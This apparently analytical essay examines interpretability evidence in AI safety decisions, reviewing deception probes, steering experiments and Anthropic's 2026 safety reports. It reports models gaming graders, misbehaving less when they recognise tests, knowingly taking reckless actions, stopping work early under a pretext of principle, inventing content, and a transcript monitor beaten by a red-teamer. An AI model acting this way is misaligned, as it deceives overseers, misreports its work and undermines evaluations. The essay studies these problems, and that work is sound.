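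A probe can have a high ranking score and still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had a ranking score of 0.979. When set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the runs in which an agent had made a false statement. When set to flag 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent of them.

The false alarms are also more serious than "2 per cent" suggests, because that rate is per turn, while the catch rate is per run. Suppose an honest run has 20 turns, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. About a third of honest runs would then set it off. If one run in ten contains a false statement, an alarm raises the probability that a run contains one from 10 to 16 per cent. A reader who applied the 2 per cent rate to whole runs would wrongly estimate 76 per cent.

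The agents that made the false statements ran on Google's Gemini, whose activations outsiders can't see. The researchers therefore replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on its activations. This may be a practical way to screen transcripts, but it analyses behavioural evidence, so it can't reveal anything about Gemini that the transcripts leave out.

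Results also vary by model. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in open models. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on models above 7 billion and more than 90 per cent of the time on versions trained to reason at length. If the trend continued in larger models, probes would work best on the models that worry people most, but the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

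They also found many separate directions that a probe could use to detect deception, from about 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others. A developer that removed one such direction and saw its probe stop detecting deception would have shown very little, since dozens of other directions might remain.

The strongest evidence that internal access helps auditors find hidden objectives comes from a blind auditing game run in 2025. One team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams tried to discover it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team that had no access to the data. The game was much closer to a safety decision than a ranking score is, because the auditors had to reach a conclusion about a whole model.

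However, the losing team lacked data as well as tools, so the result can't show how much the tools alone contributed. The auditors were also searching for something another team had planted. To learn how often they would report a hidden objective in a model that had none, the organisers would have to include some ordinary models without telling them. Both successes depended on conditions that outside evaluators seldom have. The probes needed the model's activations and a separate set of labelled examples for testing, and the auditors needed deep access to the model.

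### What a clinical model registered and what it did

Researchers may read a model's internals correctly and still misjudge what the finding means for its behaviour. Konrad and colleagues used a clinical example when they argued against making mechanistic explanation the deciding condition for release. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 flagged 65 of the 144, or 45.1 per cent. A probe on its activations had a ranking score of 98.2 per cent. Subtracting the first percentage from the second gives the 53-point gap.

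One number is a ranking score and the other is the share of hazards caught, so they measure different things. For a yes-or-no answer, the equivalent ranking score is the average of the share of hazards flagged and the share of harmless cases passed. Qwen passed 84.4 per cent of the harmless cases, so its score is about 65 and the gap is 33 points.

Part of the remaining gap arises because Basu and colleagues' software searched the answers for certain keywords and often missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version raised the share of hazards flagged to 72.9 per cent. If it added no false alarms, the gap is about 20 points.

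The probe's score may also be inflated. Doctors invented half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages, nearly all harmless. A probe that had learned only to tell invented cases from real messages would score about 83 without recognizing any hazards. Basu and colleagues' conclusion that the model's internal knowledge is "near-perfect" therefore needs a test on hazards and harmless cases from the same source.

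Their repair attempts are more informative than the gap. In a second model, built around named medical concepts, adjusting the concepts tied to each hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29. Without that comparison, the 17 corrections would have looked like a modest success. Anthropic made the same kind of comparison when it steered Opus 4.6 with directions made from sentences about trains.

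They trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards, even after correcting for the number of tests. Increasing the activation of the 20 strongest changed none of the model's 144 answers to hazardous cases. This was not a fair trial of the method, because they trained the autoencoder on about 63,000 words and word fragments, while Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million. Still, it shows that a finding can survive correction for multiple tests and be useless for changing behaviour. The most successful intervention, a strong push along the direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones, corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

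Basu and colleagues suggest instead using the probe to flag cases for a person to review. Similarly, a finding that the bookkeeping model internally represents a payment as failed may help the head of product's team catch false reports, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will act on that information.

### From "present" to "used" to "plays this role"

Hu and colleagues set out the steps between a finding like this and a mechanistic explanation. Each step needs its own evidence. First, the information must be present, meaning somebody can read it from the activations. Second, later parts of the network must depend on it. Third, the part that carries it must do the specific job the explanation assigns to it.

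Probes reach only the first step. To reach the second, researchers remove or change the information and look for a change downstream. Even finding one doesn't show what role the information plays. For example, when researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover their singing. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that depend on the region, so the experiment showed a causal connection without showing what the region does. Similarly, when researchers switch off some components of a language model, later ones partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

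The "list almost complete" box on the head of product's diagram could be at any of the three steps. The presence of this information is almost no evidence of lying, because any competent bookkeeping model, honest or not, must keep track of where it is in a list. To show that the model uses the information, the researchers could weaken the feature and see whether false reports become rarer. They would also need to weaken random directions by the same amount, in case any disturbance makes false reports rarer.

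The claim about the feature's role leads to more specific predictions. Weakening the feature should stop false reports when the payment comes last, and leave correct reports unchanged. Strengthening it early in a list should produce false reports where there were none. If false reports occur in 7 per cent of tasks with the payment last, as in the earlier example, testing the first prediction takes few tasks. If weakening the feature did nothing, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no false reports in forty such tasks.

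A failed prediction would be harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that networks often contain several routes to the same output, each sufficient on its own, and that studies of small networks have found many incompatible circuits that explain one behaviour equally well. If her model has a second route to "report success", it might make just as many false reports after she weakens the first, even though the diagram correctly shows one of their causes.

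## How safety reports and their readers use internal evidence

Safety reports are the main public record of what developers do with internal evidence. Anthropic's 2026 reports are the easiest to follow, because its researchers used similar methods on one model after another. Most of the internal findings in these reports either agreed with the behavioural tests or cast some doubt on them. Few came with an error rate, and none appears to have stopped a release.

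| Model | Internal finding | Effect on the case for safety | Check on the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Features that changed most in late training showed nothing "particularly concerning" | Strengthens it | Had raised an alarm about an earlier model |
| Opus 4.6 | Model often recognised a blackmail test without saying so, even after steering | Weakens it | No error rate |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Steering against evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour | Mostly strengthens it | No direct evidence that steering would expose a hidden problem |
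| Opus 4.8 (May) | Unspoken awareness of graders in about 5 per cent of training episodes | Weakens it | No error rate |
| Opus 4.8 | Steering against evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour | Weakens it | Control directions, one of which matched the real ones on one measure |
| Fable 5 (June) | Model registered that some reckless actions were transgressive while taking them | Weakens it | None in the summary |
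| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Recognition of a test linked to a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts | Weakens it | Little estimate of the effect on behaviour |

### Reassurance about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers compared features at several points in the later stages of training and inspected those whose activity had risen or fallen most. They saw much of what they had hoped for, such as more attention to factual accuracy after training on honesty. The same method had found a large rise in evaluation awareness in an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5. This makes the reassuring result for Opus 4.6 somewhat more credible, since a method that has never found a problem may be unable to find one. But one such finding doesn't show how often the method misses problems.

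Another internal finding made a good behavioural result less reassuring. Opus 4.6 almost never resorted to blackmail in a test that tempted it to, even when researchers steered it by weakening the directions linked to evaluation awareness. This would be strong evidence if the steered model no longer recognised the test. To check, they used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, on 50 randomly chosen words or word fragments from each transcript. Steering had nearly stopped the model from mentioning the test, but the oracle's descriptions suggested that the model still often recognised it. Someone reading only the transcripts would have thought the steering worked much better than it did.

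Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company had released only to selected customers. The report rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". It addressed evaluation awareness mainly with behavioural evidence from staff's heavy, monitored use of the model for real work, where the model was not being tested. It relied secondarily on steering, but Anthropic conceded that it had no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose misalignment that appears only when a model believes a situation is real, and it had not used steering in its most realistic audits.

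The researchers also used internal evidence in their argument about earlier models. They thought these models were unlikely to have hidden aims, mainly because the models were poor at keeping secrets and months of use had produced no warning signs. They said the limited interpretability work on recent models reassured them further. Because the miss rate of interpretability methods is unknown, this work should get about as little weight as the researchers gave it, so the published argument shows no sign of overweighting.

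### Methods with published hit rates

The same report gives much better figures for a behavioural method. A Claude model reads transcripts of work inside the company and flags suspicious ones. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a hidden side task, this monitor flagged 97 per cent of attempts by a model that could reason at length, compared with about 1 per cent of ordinary internal traffic. If real attempts looked like the test, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 97.

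Most of the monitor's alarms would still be false if real attempts were rare. With one attempt in 10,000 transcripts, about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Anthropic also reports that a staff member at METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the monitor, and that the best strategy got past it almost every time. Steering and feature comparisons had no comparable record.

Anthropic has tested its full audits, which combine behavioural and internal methods, on models with planted problems. In the most recent exercise, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but the company's transcript monitoring detected it. In earlier exercises, investigators identified the planted problem in one small model, an automated audit found seven of ten odd behaviours that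 researchers had induced with instructions, and audits then caught all seven models across two further exercises.

Adding these up gives 15 catches out of 19, a miss rate of 21 per cent. If an honest model always passed, a clean audit would lower a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden problem to 2.3 per cent. But the total mixes easy cases with hard ones, and Anthropic had optimised only one of the models extensively to make its problem hard to find. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain, because there were only six harmless models for comparison and four of them showed some concerning behaviour. The exercises also don't show how many of the 15 catches depended on internal evidence.

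### Unspoken awareness of graders in Opus 4.8

The report on Opus 4.8 contains the clearest disagreement between what a model wrote and what researchers read from its activations. It concerns graders, the programs or models that score each attempt at a task (an episode) during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts. A model that learns to please its grader instead of doing the task may look better than it is.

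Anthropic's researchers had an older model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, then reviewed the summaries for surprising behaviour. In about 0.1 per cent of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in its written reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

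To look for similar reasoning that Opus 4.8 had not written down, the researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. They sampled tens of thousands of episodes and translated the activations at 50 random points in each. A Claude model then judged whether each description was about a grader. In about 5 per cent of episodes, it found signs of awareness of grading even though the prompt had not mentioned grading and Opus 4.8 never wrote about it.

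The 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the model hides 98 per cent of its scheming. Most students know that somebody will mark their exam, but far fewer answer by guessing what the examiner wants to hear. The 5 per cent is closer to a count of students who have the examiner in mind, while the 0.1 per cent is like a count of those who wrote down a plan to please him.

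The better comparison is with episodes in which a further check judged the awareness "exploitative", meaning that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader. These made up 0.5 per cent of the sample, which is five times the written figure, not fifty times. This comparison is still loose because the 0.5 per cent includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading, and Anthropic thinks many of the cases may be harmless.

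Neither internal figure comes with an error rate, and small errors would matter a great deal. There would be a million descriptions to judge in 20,000 episodes. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a grader, the 1,000 false reports could mark nearly 5 per cent of the episodes even if the model was never aware of a grader. Errors in the other direction are also likely. If thoughts about a grader occupied 1 per cent of an episode, 50 random points would miss them 61 per cent of the time, and a true rate of about 13 per cent would be measured as 5 per cent.

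Anthropic acknowledges both kinds of uncertainty. It says the 5 per cent could be an underestimate and that it does not trust the method to give precise rates, though early experiments give it some confidence that the awareness is not just an artifact of the tool. The rates are also averages over training and may not describe the model that customers received. A useful check would be to run the same tools on a version of the model from before reinforcement learning, or on scrambled networks, which have exposed meaningless findings elsewhere in interpretability.

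The result has three broad interpretations. The model may be thinking about graders, and sometimes gaming them, more often than its written reasoning reveals. The descriptions may instead pick up something that only resembles thoughts about graders, in which case the tool meant to cover the gaps in written reasoning also has gaps. Or the awareness may be real and mostly harmless, since a competent model that has gone through millions of graded tasks would probably represent grading somewhere.

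On the last reading, the 5 per cent figure is only weak evidence about whether the model is safe. Suppose 90 per cent of models that game their graders would show this result, as would 70 per cent of models that don't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, and the result raises the probability that the model games its graders from 10 per cent to only 12.5 per cent.

The finding has more effect on how much to trust written reasoning. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 transcripts and sees no gaming. If a bad model games the grader in 0.5 per cent of episodes and always writes about it, the reviewer has only a 0.7 per cent chance of seeing none. If it writes about it in one case out of five, as the rates of 0.5 and 0.1 per cent would suggest, the chance is 37 per cent. If the reviewer initially put the chance that the model is bad at 10 per cent, the clean review would lower it to 0.07 per cent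 in the first case and 3.9 per cent in the second. Anthropic also concludes, in general terms, that written reasoning alone may not be enough for monitoring.

In its conclusions about Opus 4.8, the company gave more weight to behavioural evidence than to internal evidence. It called the growing speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the model's training. But it also reported that the model behaved better than its predecessors on most measures, including honesty about its own work, and it did not expect significant new problems.

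That may have been right, but the behavioural tests weren't aimed at the problem that the internal evidence raised, so a low failure rate on them is weaker evidence against that problem than it looks. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the assessment with discussions on the company's internal message channels, the model found the draft broadly accurate but noted that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have had better measurements.

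### A control direction that did what the real ones did

Anthropic's researchers also steered Opus 4.8 to make it less aware of being tested. They weakened three directions: one made from the same pair of sentences as for Opus 4.6, one from prompts about monitoring, and one from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when observed. For comparison, they again weakened several control directions made from irrelevant sentences. They ran each version through 200 audit scenarios.

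Weakening any of the three test-related directions made the model mention being tested less often and misbehave moderately more. The controls had similar but smaller effects, except that one reduced mentions of being tested by about as much as the test-related directions did.

A drop in the model's remarks about being tested isn't good evidence that the researchers had removed its awareness of tests. They may have disturbed the model enough that it commented less on everything. Steering at this strength measurably harmed output quality in every condition, though the same strength had caused almost no such harm in Opus 4.6. One control did so much damage that Anthropic left it out of its chart of output quality.

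The evidence on misbehaviour is better, because the test-related directions had a larger effect than the controls. Its strength depends on the number of controls. With three of each, the test-related directions would have the three largest effects by chance one time in 20.

The misbehaviour also has more than one possible explanation. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning, then ignored or omitted it in its answer. Anthropic tentatively suggests that awareness of being tested makes the model somewhat more honest and thorough. Damage from steering might produce the same pattern, since an impaired model could fail to carry its reasoning through to its answer.

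If Anthropic's suggestion is right, Opus 4.8 behaves somewhat better in tests than it will in use. If the damage explains the result, the steering experiment can't show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Either way, the ordinary audits are less reassuring. It is still somewhat reassuring that power-seeking and self-preservation stayed rare in every condition, although the model might have avoided them because it still recognised the test.

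The researchers also estimated how recognisable the audits were from the model's internals, using the three directions as probes to compare audit transcripts with real coding sessions by Anthropic employees. If the two had been indistinguishable, about half of the audit transcripts would have scored at or below the typical real session. About 30 per cent of the most realistic audits, which the researchers had based on real sessions, did so. The other audits were easier to tell apart from real sessions. This finding is modest, but it is more useful to a safety team than a more dramatic one without a comparison, because the team can use it to see which scenarios to improve.

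### What changed the published risk rating

In June, Anthropic (2026) released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, as earlier models had. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them.

For the head of product, that would be the difference between a bookkeeper who misreads an instruction and one who knowingly breaks a rule to finish on time. It should affect her choice of remedy, because clearer instructions help only the first bookkeeper. Her estimate of how often the rule-breaking happens need not change, since the testers had already counted the actions.

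The finding did not raise Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, which stayed at "very low". The original summary gave the rating as "low", and Anthropic (2026) changed it on 25 June to match the body of the report. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report*. In the September report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month.

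The rating therefore rose after break-ins, not after evidence that a model knew it was doing something wrong. This doesn't prove that the company underweighted the internal evidence. A break-in at a real company is hard to dispute, and it showed that the tests themselves could cause harm. The evidence about Fable 5 came from methods with few published error rates and concerned misbehaviour the company already knew about.

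The structure of the argument also limits how much an internal finding can change its conclusion. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes its case on misalignment in eight claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. In support of this claim, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. Internal evidence belongs mainly to the alignment assessment, so if the other three supports seem solid, even a worrying internal finding will change the conclusion only a little. Anthropic does list as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

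### How often and how much in Mythos 5.2

According to cheema, 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, compared with earlier figures of 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. In cheema's view, readers can't tell what to do with these figures. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the model's recognition of a test was connected to a concrete choice, but Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

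Without access to the model's internals, an outsider roughly estimated how much Fable 5.2's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

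According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the two results can be combined for illustration. Suppose the model recognised 43 per cent of tests and cheated in 7 per cent of those and 34 per cent of the rest. Its average cheating rate would be 22 per cent, about a third below its rate when it didn't suspect a test. Nobody has measured both figures on the same tests, and a model that notices a test for itself may react differently from one that reads about it in the prompt.

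Experimenters can measure what a model does after they tell it about a test, but they need internal evidence to learn how often it suspects a test without being told. The internal score can't show how much that suspicion affects what the model does. The behavioural evidence from Fable 5.2 was also harder to interpret because, when peralice looked closely at some runs that seemed honest, the figures the model had given for its solutions differed from those in its code.

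### What outside reviewers examined

The outside reviews that Anthropic describes in these reports mainly concern behaviour. A METR staff member attacked the transcript monitor for Mythos Preview, and METR later tested Mythos 5's ability to do AI research. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs tested how models act. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because of the model's remarks about being tested, which were also behavioural evidence, since the model wrote them.

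These reviews don't show how much weight an independent expert would give to internal evidence. A reviewer who relied on behaviour may have distrusted the internal findings, or may have been unable to check them. Testing a monitor requires transcripts and ingenuity, while checking the 5 per cent figure for Opus 4.8 would require its activations, the translation tool and labelled examples of grader awareness.

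Mythos Preview's review of the Opus 4.8 report is the closest thing to an account of how people inside the company reacted. It said that Opus 4.8's speculation about graders had caused more internal concern than any other trend. That speculation was visible in the model's written reasoning, and the evidence from activations added to it. The review also mentioned a pattern, prominent in internal discussion, in which Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. There was reportedly interpretability evidence that the model knew it was taking a shortcut, and Mythos Preview recommended that the report connect that evidence more clearly to user complaints. Mythos Preview belongs to the same family as the model under review, so its agreement is less reassuring than an outsider's would be.

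### Whether internal evidence persuades too little or too much

Some researchers expect people to give internal evidence too little weight. Ryan Greenblatt predicts in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) that findings from a model's internals won't by themselves convince enough people that it is dangerously misaligned. If a probe indicates that a model is plotting but nobody can catch it doing anything wrong, people who don't know the method can easily dismiss the result.

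The history of Anthropic's ratings fits this prediction, but it is also consistent with the company having weighed the evidence correctly. Telling the two apart would require an alarming internal finding with a known, strong likelihood ratio and no matching behaviour. The published findings don't meet these conditions. Some, such as unspoken awareness of graders, have no matching behaviour but lack error rates, and the ones about serious behaviour, such as Fable 5's reckless actions, only add detail to what testers had already seen.

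Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on the difficulty of testing deception detectors, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is unlikely to detect deception reliably but is still worth having as one of several imperfect defences. On his view, a detector that finds no deception should reassure people only slightly. This is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it doesn't know whether steering would expose hidden misalignment.

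In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has received more favour than its results justify, and that a system as complex as a large neural network may not be explainable to people in terms of small parts. They prefer to study larger patterns in a model's activations. The directions that Anthropic used for steering are closer to what they recommend than a circuit diagram is, so their argument counts against many mechanistic explanations but not against internal evidence in general.

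These views are compatible, since a field can attract too much money while its alarming findings get too little weight and its diagrams make readers too confident. For the head of product, the disagreement that matters is over which error is more likely with the particular finding she is considering.

The best reply from defenders of interpretability is that an unreliable method can still be useful if people check what it finds. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers monitored features linked to concepts such as deception and cheating, and reviewed transcripts where these were unusually active. They also started from suspicious transcripts and examined which features were active. In one, a user asked the model to describe an image that wasn't there, and it invented a description. Its written reasoning never acknowledged the problem, but a feature labelled "missing attachment" was active. This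 suggests that the model had registered that the image was missing, which is a different fault from failing to notice.

A critic could answer that success stories are easy to collect this way. The monitoring flagged any transcript in which a feature was more active than in 99 per cent of a comparison set, so each feature would flag about 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts even if nothing was wrong. Five unrelated features would together flag nearly 5 per cent. Anthropic gives examples of problems that a person confirmed, but not the share of flagged transcripts that contained one. Without that share, a reader can't tell whether the flags were good leads or whether reviewers found the problems by carefully searching a large number of transcripts.

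### Why readers might discount alarms and accept reassurance

Readers may underweight alarming internal findings and overweight reassuring ones. This is conjecture, since nobody appears to have tested it on people making safety decisions, but there are several reasons to suspect it.

When a reassuring finding about a model's internals matches clean test results, readers have no reason to look for weaknesses in the finding. They can easily object to an alarming one because the model hasn't done anything wrong. In experiments on the death penalty and abortion, people thought better of neuroscience when it supported their own side, and a company about to release a model would like the reassuring finding to be true.

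To act on a probe that signals deception, the head of product has to delay a release and explain the delay to people who see nothing wrong with the model, whereas she can accept a reassuring result by going ahead as planned. She might therefore require a much lower error rate before believing a probe that signals deception than before believing one that doesn't.

The wording of a safety report may also lead readers to give internal evidence too much weight. Anthropic rightly includes several warnings about the accuracy of the 5 per cent figure for Opus 4.8. But it reports in a single sentence, with no miss rate, that the feature comparison for Opus 4.6 showed nothing particularly concerning. A reader who goes by the number of caveats will trust the second result more, although both methods lack error rates. Reassuring results don't always come with fewer caveats, as Anthropic was frank about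 the limits of steering when the results for Mythos Preview were fairly reassuring.

Internal evidence might also lead readers to overestimate risk. In the experiments on vitamin injections, bad news about one patient influenced people more than good news did, and an alarming diagram might likewise influence a board more than a reassuring one. Whether readers overestimate or underestimate risk may depend on whether they get the finding as a story or as a percentage with caveats, and on whether they have already committed to a release.

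### What the reports can't show

A published rating is a poor measure of what a decision-maker believed. Anthropic's ratings are phrases such as "very low" and "low". If an internal finding raised an executive's estimate of the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the rating would probably stay the same, and a reader would wrongly infer that the finding had no effect. Reports also give the arguments a company is willing to defend in public, which may not be the ones that persuaded it. An executive might have been more impressed by the "missing attachment" example than by any of the test scores, or might not have read that part of the report.

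Internal evidence may have had its largest effects before anyone wrote a report. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected problems in the training of Opus 4.8 that it found by monitoring features, though it never trained the model on the feature readings. Such corrections change the model that executives later judge, but they aren't visible in the release decision. To learn how much the evidence influenced that decision, the company would have to record each decision-maker's risk estimate before and after they saw the evidence.

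## Tested ways of presenting internal and behavioural evidence

Developers could change how they present findings from inside a model without waiting for better ways to produce those findings. Researchers have tested several of these changes on readers such as people judging a language model's answers, patients choosing between drugs and health workers reading medical reviews, but none on people who make safety decisions. Other proposals for safety reports have been argued for but not tested.

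### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes a test on high-school graduates recruited online. Each person saw eight hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The language model DeepSeek R1 had solved four of them. Participants usually knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem themselves. They judged whether each of the model's answers was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

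The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each other group also saw either R1's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A second DeepSeek model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so somebody who accepted answers at random would score about 50 per cent.

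| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

On the researchers' own measure, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, although they write that explanations increased it. The one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers but also many more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. Showing arguments both for and against did the most to stop people accepting wrong answers. People who saw only the answer were 0.9 times as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, compared with 0.69 times for people who saw both sides.

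These differences are small for groups of 25, and the researchers report no significance tests. Even if every judgment were independent, a gap as large as the one between 58.0 and 46.9 per cent would appear by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Showing the full reasoning also led to a false trust rate within a point of the lowest. The advantage of showing both sides is therefore plausible but far from established.

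After each judgment, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83 per cent of the time for the one-sided arguments and 57 per cent of the time for the full reasoning, although the model that wrote the arguments had played no part in producing the answers. The published figures imply that people who found the full reasoning helpful accepted about 89 per cent of the right answers and 84 per cent of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. People who didn't find it helpful accepted about 53 per cent of the right answers and 22 per cent of the wrong ones. Some people may have called the reasoning helpful only because they had just accepted the answer.

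The researchers compare the two-sided format to peer review, in which a reviewer lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and somebody else decides. A language model can write a fluent defence of a wrong answer, and a reader who sees only the defence has no objections to weigh against it. In the paper's example, R1's answer is right and the objections are all hypothetical, such as what would happen if somebody had mishandled a substitution. A careful reader might notice that none of them identifies an actual mistake. The format would help most if objections to wrong answers were more specific, but the researchers didn't measure whether they are.

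The benefit of seeing both sides also seems to depend on what readers already know. On problems people thought they might solve given time, they judged correctly 64 per cent of the time when shown both sides and 47 per cent when shown only the answer. On problems they said they could answer at once, they judged correctly 62 per cent of the time with both sides and 80 per cent with only the answer, though these figures probably come from few answers. An interpretability researcher may likewise gain nothing from a list of objections to a circuit diagram.

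For the head of product, the objections might be that the diagram covers one failure in 14 and that the box labelled "list almost complete" may respond to something else in the prompt. The language model that wrote the objections in the experiment had no stake in the answers. A developer has a reason to choose weak objections to its own diagram, so it would be better for an outside evaluator to write them.

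### Evidence tables in medicine

Drug companies also have to describe their own products' benefits and risks. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, report that only 13 per cent of the drug advertisements they examined in popular American magazines gave any data on benefits. They propose a one-page table showing how many people had each good or bad outcome with and without the drug.

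In a national trial of drug info boxes, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Of those who also saw the boxes, 68 per cent chose the better drug, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw the standard small print. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, adds that 70 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second recognised that one drug was much more effective. In a companion trial of heart disease drugs, 72 per cent of people with the box correctly read how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9 per cent of those without it. Most of those without it overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

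The comparison groups had no figures for the drugs' benefits, so the trials show that people can use numbers when they get them, but not that a table works better than a paragraph with the same numbers. Schwartz and Woloshin declare a financial interest as founders and shareholders of the company Informulary.

One of their later trials, with 2,944 people, is closer to the problem of internal evidence. It tested a brief explanation of surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as cholesterol that stand in for what patients care about. Participants chose between a drug that reduced heart attacks and one that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. Among those who read the explanation, 71 per cent chose the first drug, compared with 59 per cent of the others. An inactive deception feature is a surrogate for honesty, much as suppressing irregular heartbeats was a surrogate for survival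 in the trial of heart drugs. A sentence saying so would be easy to add beside the finding, though 29 per cent of the people who read the explanation still chose the wrong drug.

Medical researchers have tested similar tables on professionals. Cochrane, an international network, publishes long reviews that pool the trials of a treatment. A summary-of-findings table puts a review's main results on one page, with a rating of the quality of the evidence for each. Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010), in *Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval*, gave 33 Cochrane staff a review with or without such a table. Of those with the table, 93 per cent correctly stated the risk for untreated patients, compared with 44 per cent of those without it. For treated patients, the figures were 87 and 11 per cent. The table also cut the time people needed to find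 the risk for untreated patients from four minutes to 90 seconds.

It was less clear whether the table helped people identify which outcomes mattered. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a systematic review, reports that 53 per cent identified them with the table and 33 per cent without it, but the trial was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

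In a trial of an earlier version of the table with 72 people, 68 per cent of those who had it said the important results were easy to find, against 40 per cent of those who didn't. But when the researchers then asked people to work out the risk for treated patients, many got it wrong. The table showed the treatment's effect as a difference, such as nine fewer cases per 1,000, and the researchers replaced this with the risk itself. Satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed the problem, so anyone designing a table for safety reports would need to ask readers questions that have right answers.

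Reporting only the relative change in a rate can mislead. Schwartz and Woloshin cite an advertisement that claimed a drug cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. The risk over four years had fallen from 2.8 to 1.5 per cent. A developer that reports halving its model's false payment reports should also give the rates before and after.

The figures in a drug facts box come mainly from the US drug regulator's review of the company's trials. An AI developer would usually have to fill in a similar box with results from its own tests, so the neat format would not make the numbers more trustworthy.

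### Counts in place of percentages

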